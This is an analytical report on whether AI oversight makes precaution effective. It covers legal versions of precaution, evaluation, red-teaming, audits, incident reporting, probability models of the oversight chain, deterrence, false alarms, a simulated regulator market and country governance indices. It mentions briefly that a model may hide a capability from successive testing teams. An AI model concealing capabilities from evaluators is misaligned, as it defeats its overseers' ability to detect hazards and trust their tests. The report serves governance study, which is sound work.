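# Measuring whether AI oversight can make precaution effective

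## Precaution, oversight and the capacity to carry it out

Precaution means taking protective measures against a serious possible harm before there is proof that it will occur. The possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI) range from a misread brain scan to, in the view of some researchers, human extinction. Governments that want to act early usually do not know how likely a given harm is. They depend on oversight, in which people use testing, inspection, reporting and enforcement to check an AI system and, if necessary, correct it, restrict it or withdraw it. An authority's capacity to carry out this work, called governance capacity, consists of legal powers, staff, money, access to AI systems, and procedures for acting on what the staff find.

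A legislature can demand precaution without providing any of these. Test reports, certificates and registers can also pile up without changing which systems companies release. Finding out whether oversight makes precaution effective therefore requires evidence, which is harder to get than the amount of paperwork might lead one to expect.

### What precaution means in law

Precaution entered law through environmental policy. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) traces it to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of German policy in the mid-1970s. A widely cited international statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for putting off cost-effective measures. States apply the approach only "according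 to their capabilities", which on a plain reading means that a state with few chemists owes less precaution against chemicals than a state with many.

Eight years later, the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explained how the European Commission, the EU's executive, would apply the principle. Officials must first identify a potentially harmful effect and evaluate the available data. Precaution applies if the risk remains uncertain after that evaluation. Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk a society accepts, and doing nothing can be legitimate. An authority that does act must keep its measures proportionate to its chosen level of protection, treat like cases alike, and stay consistent with its measures in similar areas. It must also compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting and not acting, and revise the measures as evidence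 comes in. The options range from funding research to a total ban. The Commission also expected research to continue while a measure was in force. Discussing food-safety measures under world trade rules, it warned that budget constraints should not excuse excessive delays in getting results.

Lawyers still disagree about how much the principle demands, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, usefully distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. Under the weak version, uncertainty is no reason for inaction, so a government may regulate before it fully understands a risk, but it need not. Principle 15 is the standard example. Under the strong version, some regulation is the default response to a serious threat, and whoever wants to go ahead must first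 show that the activity is safe or its risks acceptable. Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a text of this kind at a meeting in Wisconsin in January 1998. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public.

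United States law already applies the strong version to new medicines, which a company cannot sell until it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When Sachs wrote, the burden of proof for industrial chemicals was instead on the Environmental Protection Agency, which had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a substance. Sachs blamed that arrangement for crippling chemical regulation. The Commission accepted a reversed burden of proof for medicines, pesticides and food additives, but elsewhere only case by case. Critics such as Sunstein call the strong version "paralyzing", because regulation creates risks of its own.

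For AI, the choice between the two versions affects what a regulator must be able to do. A regulator that must make the case against a system needs its own means of finding hazards, while one that requires developers to show safety first needs staff who can judge their safety arguments. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to act against the possibility of human extinction from AI, although they acknowledge that scientists have reached no consensus on whether AI poses such a threat. Even if every court accepted that argument, governments would still need a way to find and stop dangerous systems.

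Policymakers might also need this capacity early. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with a pandemic. Closing a border helps most at the start, when officials know least, and may help little once the infection has spread. They argue that it may be too late to intervene effectively by the time anyone properly understands what a new AI system can do, so policymakers need the capacity and resources to act on limited information. The analogy suits hazards that spread fast better than it suits a biased hiring tool, where a late correction still helps the next applicant.

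### Five instruments

Authorities and developers have five main instruments for finding and stopping hazardous AI systems.

In pre-deployment evaluation, testers examine a model before its developer releases it. They set it tasks that would reveal a dangerous capability, such as finding a weakness in software, and also examine its behaviour and safeguards. The evaluation produces a set of scores and usually a judgement about whether the model has crossed some threshold of danger. The developer's own staff do much of this work, but government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test some advanced models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six AI oversight arrangements, uses the UK institute as its example of pre-deployment evaluation.

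In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or to misuse it. The people may be employees, contractors or outside volunteers, and they can work before or after release. A red team delivers a list of the attacks that worked and the failures it found. The list can prove that problems exist, but an empty list may mean either that the system is sound or that the team was weak.

In a third-party audit, someone other than the developer examines the developer or a system against stated criteria. The audit can happen before release or at intervals afterwards, and it ends in a report, an opinion or a certificate. Audits vary greatly in depth, from reading a company's policies and interviewing its managers to testing the model itself.

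In incident reporting, a developer, a business that uses the system or a member of the public sends an account of something that has gone wrong to an authority or a public database. Laws and codes usually require reports only for serious incidents, meaning those harmful enough to cross a stated threshold. Over time the reports should reveal patterns that no single victim could see. Coverage is uneven. The FDA keeps a database of adverse events involving medical devices, while Rost found no systematic way to report errors by the programs that some American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

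Post-deployment monitoring is the continuing observation of a system in use, by its provider, its users or an authority. It produces data about faults, complaints and misuse. It protects people only if there is also a withdrawal power, which is the legal authority to limit a system's availability, take it off the market or order its recall. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the 2000 guidelines, lists stopping distribution and ordering withdrawal as examples of precaution, and EU law now provides such powers for AI. The FDA already has them for medical devices, including the more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices that, by Rost's count, it had authorised by early 2025.

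### The oversight chain

Evaluation, red-teaming, audit and incident reporting produce information, but this information protects people only if somebody uses it to change what is on the market. First, someone must test or observe the system under conditions in which the hazard can appear. Someone must then notice the hazard and recognise it as one. The finding must reach a person with authority over the system, who must judge it serious enough and decide to act. Finally, the restriction must actually make the system unavailable or safer before most of the harm occurs. These steps of testing, detection, reporting, decision and restriction form the oversight chain. Good work at one step is lost if the next fails, so formal models of oversight multiply the probabilities of the steps.

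An oversight regime can have every instrument and still fail to prevent harm. In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release an AI assistant that advises parents on medicines. When a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, the assistant sometimes reads the figure as kilograms and recommends more than twice the correct dose.

Evaluators test the assistant before release with 2,000 questions, all with weights in kilograms, and it passes. The red team finds the fault and lists it as item 41 of 60 in a report to the company. No rule requires the company to fix anything before the launch, and the launch goes ahead. An auditor then confirms that the company has a red team and a procedure for handling its findings, and issues a certificate. Two children fall ill. The hospital tells the company, which doesn't have to report a serious incident until it has established the cause. Four months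 later, it is still investigating. Meanwhile, the regulator's monitoring staff notice a rise in complaints. The regulator can withdraw the assistant only after a technical finding, and its two engineers have a five-month backlog. By the time they open the file, the company has replaced the assistant with a new version, and the regulator closes the case.

The faulty assistant stayed on sale just as long as it would have without a regulator, even though nobody broke a rule. The regulator could still list an evaluation, a red-team exercise, a certificate and a monitoring alert in its annual report. A rule against launching with an unresolved finding about dosage would have kept the assistant off the market.

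### Symbolic oversight

Oversight is symbolic when it exists in rules, documents or ceremonies but does not change which systems companies release or keep in use. Long before governments began to regulate AI, sociologists had explained how organisations end up with this kind of oversight.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why departments, policies and procedures spread even where nobody could show that they improved the work. They argued that an organisation gains legitimacy by adopting the structures its society considers proper, whether or not those structures achieve anything. Legitimacy brings support and resources and improves the organisation's chances of survival. But official procedures often fit the daily work badly, so the organisation decouples the two, keeping the procedures on display while letting practice differ from them. Managers keep inspection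 rare and ceremonial because it might expose the gap. They also avoid data on results. Hospitals, Meyer and Rowan wrote, try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Accrediting agencies and government departments cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because close inspection would be less comfortable for everyone.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling especially where outsiders find the product hard to appraise. AI safety is a good example, since neither a customer nor a minister can see whether a model is safe. However, their article offers a theory with illustrations. They did not measure how common decoupling is, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. They even allowed that staff who profess confidence in a procedure may work harder behind the scenes to make things run.

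Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied a similar argument to legal compliance in a 1992 article on American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination at work without clearly defining it. According to the account of the article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, employers therefore had to work out what discrimination meant and measure their own compliance. Many responded with equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which were visible signs of compliance but might not change whom they hired and promoted. Developers could respond the same way to an AI law that requires "appropriate" testing and leaves each of them to decide what is appropriate.

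The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors tend to examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations rearrange themselves to give auditors something to check. The audit, in his account, becomes a ritual that reassures people whatever the quality of the work. The certificate in the invented case was based on this kind of audit, since the auditor confirmed that a procedure existed but never looked at a dose.

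*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility for preventing harm but not the agency to do so. An employee in that position may act in good faith and file every form, yet still have no means of stopping anything.

Distinguishing effective oversight from symbolic oversight requires asking whether the outcome would have been different without it. If an evaluator recommends postponing a release that the developer had already postponed for commercial reasons, the evaluation looks successful but has made no difference. An evaluation that finds nothing may still have worked, if the developer removed a dangerous capability months earlier because it knew an evaluator would look. Similarly, a withdrawal power that no authority has ever used may have no effect or may be a strong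 deterrent, and the number of withdrawals alone is not enough to determine which.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Evidence on AI oversight comes from three kinds of measure. Input measures describe what an authority has, such as the number of engineers at the UK AISI who can test an advanced model. Output measures describe what it does, such as the number of models it tested before release in a given year. Outcome measures describe what changes as a result, such as a fall in the number of patients misdiagnosed because of faulty AI software.

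Some assessments may cover only inputs and outputs, because these are easier to count than outcomes. Rost, for instance, rates the accountability of the FDA's regime for AI devices as "strong" because the agency reviews devices before sale, collects reports of adverse events, and can order recalls and withdraw authorisation. Many AI regulators lack these powers. But the rating is one analyst's judgement of institutions, and it cannot be used to work out how many patients the FDA has spared from harm. Gaube and colleagues set a stricter standard, based on outcomes. They assess the effectiveness of human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

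That standard is hardest to apply where precaution matters most, to harms that are severe and rare. Suppose oversight halves the annual chance of a catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without the catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, without oversight and 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, with it. A decade without a catastrophe is likely either way, so it is almost no evidence that the oversight worked. It is also weak evidence about the size of the risk, because at the conventional 95% confidence level it rules out only annual chances above roughly 26%. Demonstrating the halving by ordinary statistical standards would take something like 5,000 years of records with oversight and as many without it.

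For frequent harms, researchers get around this by pooling the experience of many users, such as thousands of hospitals with similar devices. Pooling helps less with the most capable AI models because many products run on the same underlying model. Kolt and colleagues point out that failures in such products may be correlated. A thousand applications of one model may therefore amount statistically to little more than a single case. Developers also replace their models often, so the safety record of one model is a poor guide to its successor. And they improve their safeguards for their own reasons, so even a clear fall in harm would not show that the regulator had caused it.

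Researchers can observe the earlier steps of the chain much more often than the catastrophe. They can plant a fault in a model and see whether testers catch it, count the days before a report reaches the authority, or check whether a withdrawal order removed a system from use. Success at any one of these steps is not enough to prevent a catastrophe, as in the invented case, where the red team did find the fault.

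## Models of when oversight changes what developers do

An authority can do well at most steps of the oversight chain and still stop few hazardous systems. The chance that it stops one in time is a product of five probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(tested) × P(detected | tested) × P(reported | detected) × P(acted on | reported) × P(effective | acted on)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor after the first is the chance of success among only the systems that passed the previous step.

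### Where the chain loses most

The figures in this example are illustrative. They follow 1,000 hazardous systems through the chain.

| Step | Chance of success | Systems left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tests the system | 0.9 | 900 |
| The test reveals the hazard | 0.7 | 630 |
| The finding reaches the authority | 0.8 | 504 |
| The authority acts on it | 0.5 | 252 |
| The restriction works in time | 0.9 | 227 |

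The authority stops about 23% of the hazardous systems, although four of the five steps succeed at least 70% of the time. Raising the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase that share to 41%, even though the decision to act loses fewer systems (252) than detection does (270). Raising the chance of detection from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the share only to 29%, because the authority would still ignore half of the findings it receives.

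The weakest step also limits the share of hazardous systems that oversight can stop. As long as the authority acts on only half of the reports, it can't stop more than half of the hazardous systems, however good its testers are. Even without a weak step, a long chain needs every step to be very reliable. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time stop 59% of hazardous systems, and stopping 90% would take a success rate of about 98% at every step.

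The multiplication is sound, but improving one step may alter another. A more sensitive test usually raises more false alarms, and officials who have seen many of them may hesitate to act on the next report. If detection rises to 0.9 but the chance of action falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the overall chance falls to 0.20, lower than before. A developer that expects a report to lead to a ban also has a reason to report less. Raising the chance of action to 0.9 would leave the overall chance unchanged if it cut the chance of reporting from 0.8 to about 0.44.

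Monitoring after release helps, though less than one might hope. Suppose it gives the authority a second opportunity to find each hazard, with the same chances as before. Two independent chains would stop 40% of hazardous systems, ignoring any harm done before the second one succeeds. If the same hesitant official decides in both chains, and decides the same way each time, they would stop 34%.

### Deterrence

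Oversight may do much of its good through systems that the authority never has to stop, because developers fix them or drop them in anticipation. The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard model of this effect in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A would-be offender compares the gain from an offence with the punishment, weighted by the chance of receiving it. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a sanction deters if

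p × F > g

where p is the chance of being sanctioned, F is the cost of the sanction to the company and g is the gain from breaking the rule.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Suppose that skipping a required evaluation would let this developer launch a month early and earn an extra €100 million. The maximum fine deters the developer only if the chance of receiving it is above one in three. At a 20% chance, the expected fine is €60 million, so the developer gains €40 million on average by breaking the rule. If the early launch were worth more than €300 million, even a guaranteed fine would not deter the developer.

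In Becker's model, a government can spend less on policing by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more severely, but a cap on fines limits this option. Once the fine is at its maximum, the authority can deter more only by raising the chance of a sanction, which takes inspectors and access, or by threatening a sanction that costs more than the fine. If a three-month withdrawal would cost the same developer €600 million in lost profit, a 20% chance of it is an expected loss of €120 million, which outweighs the gain from launching early. The power to order a withdrawal might therefore deter more than fines, provided that companies believe the authority would use it.

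The condition assumes that companies know roughly how likely a sanction is and treat it as a cost. Field trials of inspection could test whether real companies do so. The condition also doesn't measure safety. A large enough fine for failing to write a risk assessment will get companies to write one, but whether their products become less dangerous depends on what the rule requires. Strong deterrence is therefore compatible with the symbolic oversight that Meyer and Rowan would lead one to expect.

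In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that some companies comply because they fear punishment, but many also respond to persuasion, a sense of duty or concern for their reputation. A regulator that starts with punishment can make a cooperative company resentful, but one that only persuades encourages companies to exploit it. They therefore proposed an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator begins with advice and persuasion, moves to warnings and then to civil and criminal penalties if the company does not cooperate, and suspends or revokes the company's licence only as a last resort. When the company starts cooperating, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

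The sanctions in the middle of the pyramid also make threats more believable. An authority whose only power is a total ban will hesitate to use it over a late report, and companies will know this. In Becker's terms, the penalty F is enormous, but the probability p of incurring it is close to zero. The top of the pyramid matters too, because persuasion works better when both sides know what sanctions will follow if it fails.

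Gradual escalation suits repeated dealings in which each breach does limited damage, but it is poorly suited to a single irreversible release, where the harm may occur while the regulator is still issuing warnings. An AI authority could use the full pyramid for late paperwork and start near the top when testers find a severe hazard. Developers would need to know in advance which findings trigger the faster route, or the threat could not influence their plans.

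### False alarms

When hazardous systems are rare, even a fairly accurate test produces more false alarms than real ones. An authority that ignores half of the warnings it receives may therefore have learned that most are wrong, even if it looks negligent.

Suppose developers release 100 systems in a year, two of them hazardous. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, so on average it catches 1.6 of the two. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, so it also flags 4.9 of the 98 harmless systems. Only about a quarter of the flagged systems (1.6 of 6.5) are hazardous. Someone who hears that the test has a 5% false-alarm rate might easily assume that 95% of its warnings are right.

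*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Staff who learn to dismiss alerts will also dismiss some correct ones.

The result depends heavily on the share of systems that are hazardous. If 20 of the 100 systems were hazardous, 80% of the same test's warnings would be correct. An authority can get some of this benefit by testing the most capable or most widely used systems first, if hazards are more common among them. Reducing false alarms also helps. If the false alarm rate were 1% instead of 5%, about 62% of the flagged systems in the original example would be hazardous.

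Another option is to test every flagged system a second time. If the second test has the same accuracy and makes its errors independently, 84% of the systems that fail both tests are hazardous. However, only 64% of the hazardous systems fail both tests, because each test misses some. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that hides a capability from one team may hide it from the next.

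A precautionary authority may still be right to act on a warning that is probably false. Holding back all 6.5 flagged systems delays 4.9 harmless ones to stop 1.6 hazardous ones, or about three harmless systems for each hazardous one. This is worthwhile if one hazardous release does more than about three times as much harm as one unnecessary delay. Delay is almost certainly worthwhile for a system that might help someone cause an epidemic, but it isn't for a program that sometimes recommends the wrong film.

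The authority needs its test's error rates to make this calculation, and it can't learn them from its ordinary work. When it blocks a flagged system, nobody finds out whether the system would have caused harm. Measuring detection rates requires controlled tests in which the researchers know which systems have the fault.

### A simulated market with a regulator

The calculations so far treat a developer as a fixed probability or as a company weighing a single decision. In a real market, developers also react to rivals, customers, investors and the press. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates these reactions. The simulation has six developers, an evaluator that publishes scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), a media outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run covers 40 simulated months. In one version,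 large language models plan for the developers, the funders and the regulator. In the other, all participants follow fixed rules.

Each developer has a true level of capability in six areas, including reasoning, coding and safety, which no other participant can observe. Every month it divides its budget among research, safety and product work. The regulator sees benchmark scores, market shares, recent incidents, headlines and company announcements. It has a set of escalating measures, much like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. It can request voluntary commitments, publish an advisory, require safety disclosures, commission an audit or impose a sanction, and it can also open an emergency investigation. An audit makes the developer's research 15% less efficient for three months, but the regulator cannot use it to block a release.

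Evaluators often keep test questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. In their main experiment, Dave and colleagues compared public benchmarks with secret ones by measuring the gap between a developer's score and how well its model served the customers whose needs most resembled the benchmark. When language models made the plans, secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

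The simulation's clinical reasoning benchmark is an example of how secrecy can backfire. The public version mostly rewards medical knowledge, while the secret version gives somewhat more credit for general reasoning. The developers' models are stronger at general reasoning because other benchmarks have rewarded it, so their scores rise although they are no better for hospitals. A government evaluator could have the same problem if its secret tests measured something slightly different from the hazard it cared about.

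In the rule-based version, the change went in the same direction for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. When the researchers scored the secret benchmarks the same way as the public ones and changed only how scores were reported, the consistent pattern disappeared, which supports their explanation. But the result depends on which benchmarks the market starts with. When they added a test of specialist expertise to the starting set, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs.

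The simulation offers much less evidence about regulation. In one run that the researchers describe, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month after a critical incident. The regulator commissioned an audit five months later, long after customers had reacted. The researchers also tried removing the regulator. This and several similar changes had effects on market concentration that were small or varied in direction from run to run, so they drew no conclusion. These results don't show that regulators are useless, because market concentration is a poor measure of safety and this regulator's audits had no power to stop anything.

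Some of the rules would also make a favourable result hard to interpret. Dave and colleagues built the model so that a developer's chance of an incident falls as it spends more of its budget on safety, and falls by a quarter while it is under sanction. If sanctions reduced incidents in a future run, the result would partly reflect that assumption. The simulation also leaves little room for deterrence. The language models that plan for the developers receive no information about the regulator's interventions except through their effects, so the threat of a sanction can hardly change their plans in advance.

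The researchers have specified a more relevant experiment but have not run it. A developer would promise a certain level of future safety spending, and the regulator would check later and penalise a broken promise. The experiment would test whether a credible check makes developers keep voluntary commitments under competition, at least in the simulated market.

Dave and colleagues describe their model as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction about any real market. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is possible under stated assumptions, and which of those assumptions it depends on. It can't supply the five probabilities in the oversight chain or estimate how many harmful releases an audit regime would prevent. The model is most useful to regulators as a reason to check whether their secret tests reward the same abilities as the public tests they replace.

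### Risks on both sides

Even an effective authority could do harm by stopping the wrong things. Sunstein objected to strong precaution on this basis, because it gives no guidance if every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Delaying approval of a medicine protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to favor one option only because people focus on vivid dangers and overlook those that precaution creates.

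Suppose the flagged systems in the false-alarm example are diagnostic tools, each of which would save ten lives a month if it were sound. Holding back a sound one for three months would mean 30 deaths it could have prevented. With the error rates above, holding back every flagged tool saves lives overall only if a hazardous one would kill more than about 90 people before the authority could withdraw it. That seems unlikely for many medical tools, and an authority might do better to allow a limited release and watch the results closely.

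Sunstein's argument defeats a version of precaution that counts only the risks of going ahead. It doesn't defeat the European Commission's version, under which officials already weigh both sides. It also doesn't defeat the default rule that Sachs defends, because a developer can overturn that rule with evidence of safety. The default still has downsides while the developer gathers the evidence, and the comparison should include them.

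The two kinds of error also differ in how easily an authority can correct them. It can release a delayed product next year, though that won't help the people who died waiting. After a large enough catastrophe, it may be unable to correct anything. Sunstein accepted part of this point in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which defends a narrower principle for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, but still asks regulators to consider the costs of their precautions. For AI, this favours strong precaution against a few extreme hazards and an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits for most products. It also gives an authority a reason to invest in tests that make fewer errors of both kinds.

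### Resilience instead of restriction

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that restricting releases is the best response. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on advances in capability. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, which they call the most neglected part. Resilience here means society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by patching software quickly or keeping a hospital running when its computers fail.

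The last factor in the oversight chain, the chance that a restriction is effective, falls if capable models are widely available. An authority may block a model that can find weaknesses in software, but attackers could then use a similar one from another country. If this cut the chance that a restriction is effective from 0.9 to 0.3, the overall chance of stopping the hazard would drop from 23% to 8%. Better tests and officials who are more willing to act would do little to fix this. Wide availability matters less when a fault is particular to one product. For example, withdrawing a faulty medical assistant removes that fault from use even if competitors sell other assistants.

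Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to shape technology around them. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. This is close to Sunstein's point about the harm that precaution can do. But they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time to shape its effects, and their own research programme includes frequent evaluations meant to give early warning of what AI can do. A society trying to become resilient needs to know which attacks to prepare for, so pre-deployment evaluation is useful even if no authority ever blocks a release.

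Using both approaches reduces expected harm more than using either alone. With the original figures, the authority fails to prevent 77% of the expected harm from hazardous systems. Raising the chance of action to 0.9 cuts this to 59%. Leaving the authority as it is and halving the damage from each failure cuts it to about 39%, which supports the case for resilience if halving the damage is feasible. Doing both cuts it to about 30%. For a harm that society can't absorb, such as human extinction, resilience after the event can't help, so only prevention can reduce the expected harm.

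Biosecurity specialists already combine the two. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Its prevention measures cover general-purpose AI models as well as the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), published after scientists used AI to help produce novel viruses, calls for layered defences before AI-enabled biological weapons are shown to work. It is an opinion piece, but its reasoning is precautionary because waiting for proof would mean waiting for an attack.

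Resilience also takes time to build. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can safeguard against its risks. A power company that already depends on a model can't rely on defences it plans to have in three years. Until those defences exist, restricting a dangerous release may be the only protection available, and the delay is most useful if the company uses it to build them.

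## Country and policy indices: what can be counted from documents

Nobody has measured the five probabilities in the oversight chain for a real authority. It is much easier to find out whether a country has the parts of the chain, such as a law that requires incident reports, an institute that tests models or a power to withdraw a product. Researchers do this through document coding, in which they read laws, official websites and company publications, answer a fixed list of questions about them, and turn the answers into scores or percentages.

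Document coding can cover many countries with little effort, but it is better at finding gaps than at showing that anything works. It can show that a country has no withdrawal power and will therefore probably fail at the last step of the chain, but a country may have that power and never use it.

### Twenty-four countries and 130 questions

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for risks from the most capable AI. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. The countries include the United States, China and the United Kingdom, as well as Thailand, Egypt and Ethiopia. The assessment covers six dimensions: institutions, technical safety, verification, risk monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. These contain 22 indicators, made up of 130 yes-or-no questions,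 for a total of 3,120 answers across the 24 countries.

Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026, and enforcement and other actions count if they took place between January 2024 and that date. A rule counts only if it mentions AI, so a general duty to report faulty medical devices does not count, even if it covers devices that use AI. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, so one new regulation can improve the results of all three.

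The researchers gave each country a separate tier for each of the 22 indicators, from S at the top through A, B and C to D, but no overall score or rank. They describe S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". A country's tier on an indicator depends on particular combinations of "yes" answers, not on how many there are.

Incident reporting, for example, has six questions: whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for sharing the information, published records of officials handling a specific incident, and official responses to incidents listed in public databases. A country that passes a law requiring developers to report serious incidents and sets up a website to receive the reports is in tier B. It reaches A when officials publish a record of receiving or handling an incident. To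 reach S, it also needs the arrangements for sharing information and either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident in a public database.

The lower tiers produce some odd results. A country can get B for a reporting website that nobody has ever used, while a country whose officials dealt with a real incident may get only C if it has no website, legal duty or sharing arrangement. A country with none of these things and no experience of an incident is in D.

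The criteria for three other indicators matter most for the oversight chain:

| Indicator | Tier S | Tier A | Tier B | Tier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and audit | Published red-team results, published tests of whole systems or agents, and arrangements for assessment before release | Both kinds of published result; or assessment arrangements, system tests and official guidance | Red-team results alone; or assessment arrangements plus system tests or guidance | Assessment arrangements, system tests or guidance |
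| Deployment control | Approval or filing rules, required safeguards, published access controls, a means of suspension or withdrawal, and an actual restriction since 2024 | A means of suspension and an actual restriction, plus either approval rules or both required safeguards and published safety tests | Approval rules or required safeguards, plus published access controls, published safety tests or an actual restriction | Approval rules, required safeguards, published access controls or a means of suspension |
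| Independent verification | Mandatory outside assessment before use, an official certification scheme or accreditation of certifiers, continuing supervision, and published findings | Mandatory assessment or an official scheme, plus supervision or published findings | Mandatory assessment, an official scheme or accreditation; or certified organisations plus supervision | Certified organisations |

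The red-teaming criteria count the work of companies as well as governments. If a developer publishes red-team results and agent tests for its own model, its home country can reach tier A even if no public official has tested anything. The indicator therefore partly measures whether a country has a large AI developer.

Independent verification is also fairly easy to achieve on paper. The official scheme can be voluntary, so a government can reach tier A by recognising a certificate and publishing the findings behind it. A scheme of audits like the one in the invented medicine assistant case could qualify.

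Deployment control is stricter, because tier A requires an authority to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI product. This follows from the assessment's sensible rule that adopting a law does not count as implementing it. For questions about implementation, the researchers looked for a record of enforcement, an emergency exercise or a response to an incident. The rule guards against rewarding symbolic oversight, but a country whose power to withdraw products works purely as a deterrent can't rise above tier B.

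### What the 24 countries have

About two-thirds of the countries have stable arrangements for setting standards, and about as many have them for monitoring risks. More than half have them for laws and for coordination between agencies. The share falls to just over 40% for independent verification and to under 40% for red-teaming and audit. About a quarter have stable arrangements for incident reporting, and about a fifth for deployment control.

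Most of these governments therefore have standards and a means of watching for risks, but few can show that they receive incident reports and restrict systems. Only about a fifth of the countries have stable arrangements for the last step of the oversight chain, so at most that many have them for every step. The true share could be zero, because the countries that restrict products may not be the ones that test them.

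The gap between two-thirds for standards and a fifth for deployment control is partly because the standards criteria are easier to meet. A country reaches tier A for standards if it has a national AI standard, takes part in the main international committee, and has at least one of a certification scheme, a recent update or a published plan. Its national standard can be an exact copy of an international one. Deployment control requires an authority to have confronted a company.

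Small differences mean little with only 24 countries. Each country makes up about four percentage points, so the difference between a quarter and a fifth is about one country. If one authority suspended one chatbot, deployment control could match incident reporting. The report finds that high-income countries are better prepared overall, but its poorest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, which is too few to say much about poorer countries.

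### Who tests, and who can act on the result

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) codes individual provisions instead of whole countries. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of the most capable models but has some influence over how people use them. The sample includes the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, and thirteen of the twenty jurisdictions are also in the World Internet Conference's assessment. The paper covers 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills found by 30 July 2026. These contain 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting for general-purpose AI, of which only 22% are in binding law.

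Evaluation accounted for 136 provisions. Forty-three assigned the work to organisations that use AI systems, 40 to providers and 30 to national authorities. Another 23 set up institutes, testing programmes and similar initiatives without requiring anyone to test. Ninety provisions allowed or called for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Most named a type of test but did not specify a benchmark, a threshold or what would count as failing. A developer could satisfy such a provision by testing its own model and deciding that the results were good enough.

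Fewer than a third of the provisions on risk assessment applied to a model before its release. Fewer than a quarter required the assessor to share the result with a named authority, so assessors could find many hazards and never report them.

Only six of the 136 evaluation provisions were binding, and only four of those required someone to carry out an evaluation. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on what it found. The UK AISI, for instance, tests models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot require a company to change its model.

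The UK institute publishes red-team results and tests of AI agents, which would be enough for tier A under the World Internet Conference's criteria. Schwab and colleagues treat the same institute as an example of capacity without authority. Both judgements are reasonable, because the tier depends on whether testing takes place, while Schwab and colleagues are concerned with whether a bad result has consequences. A minister who saw only the tier might conclude that the UK could stop a model that failed its tests.

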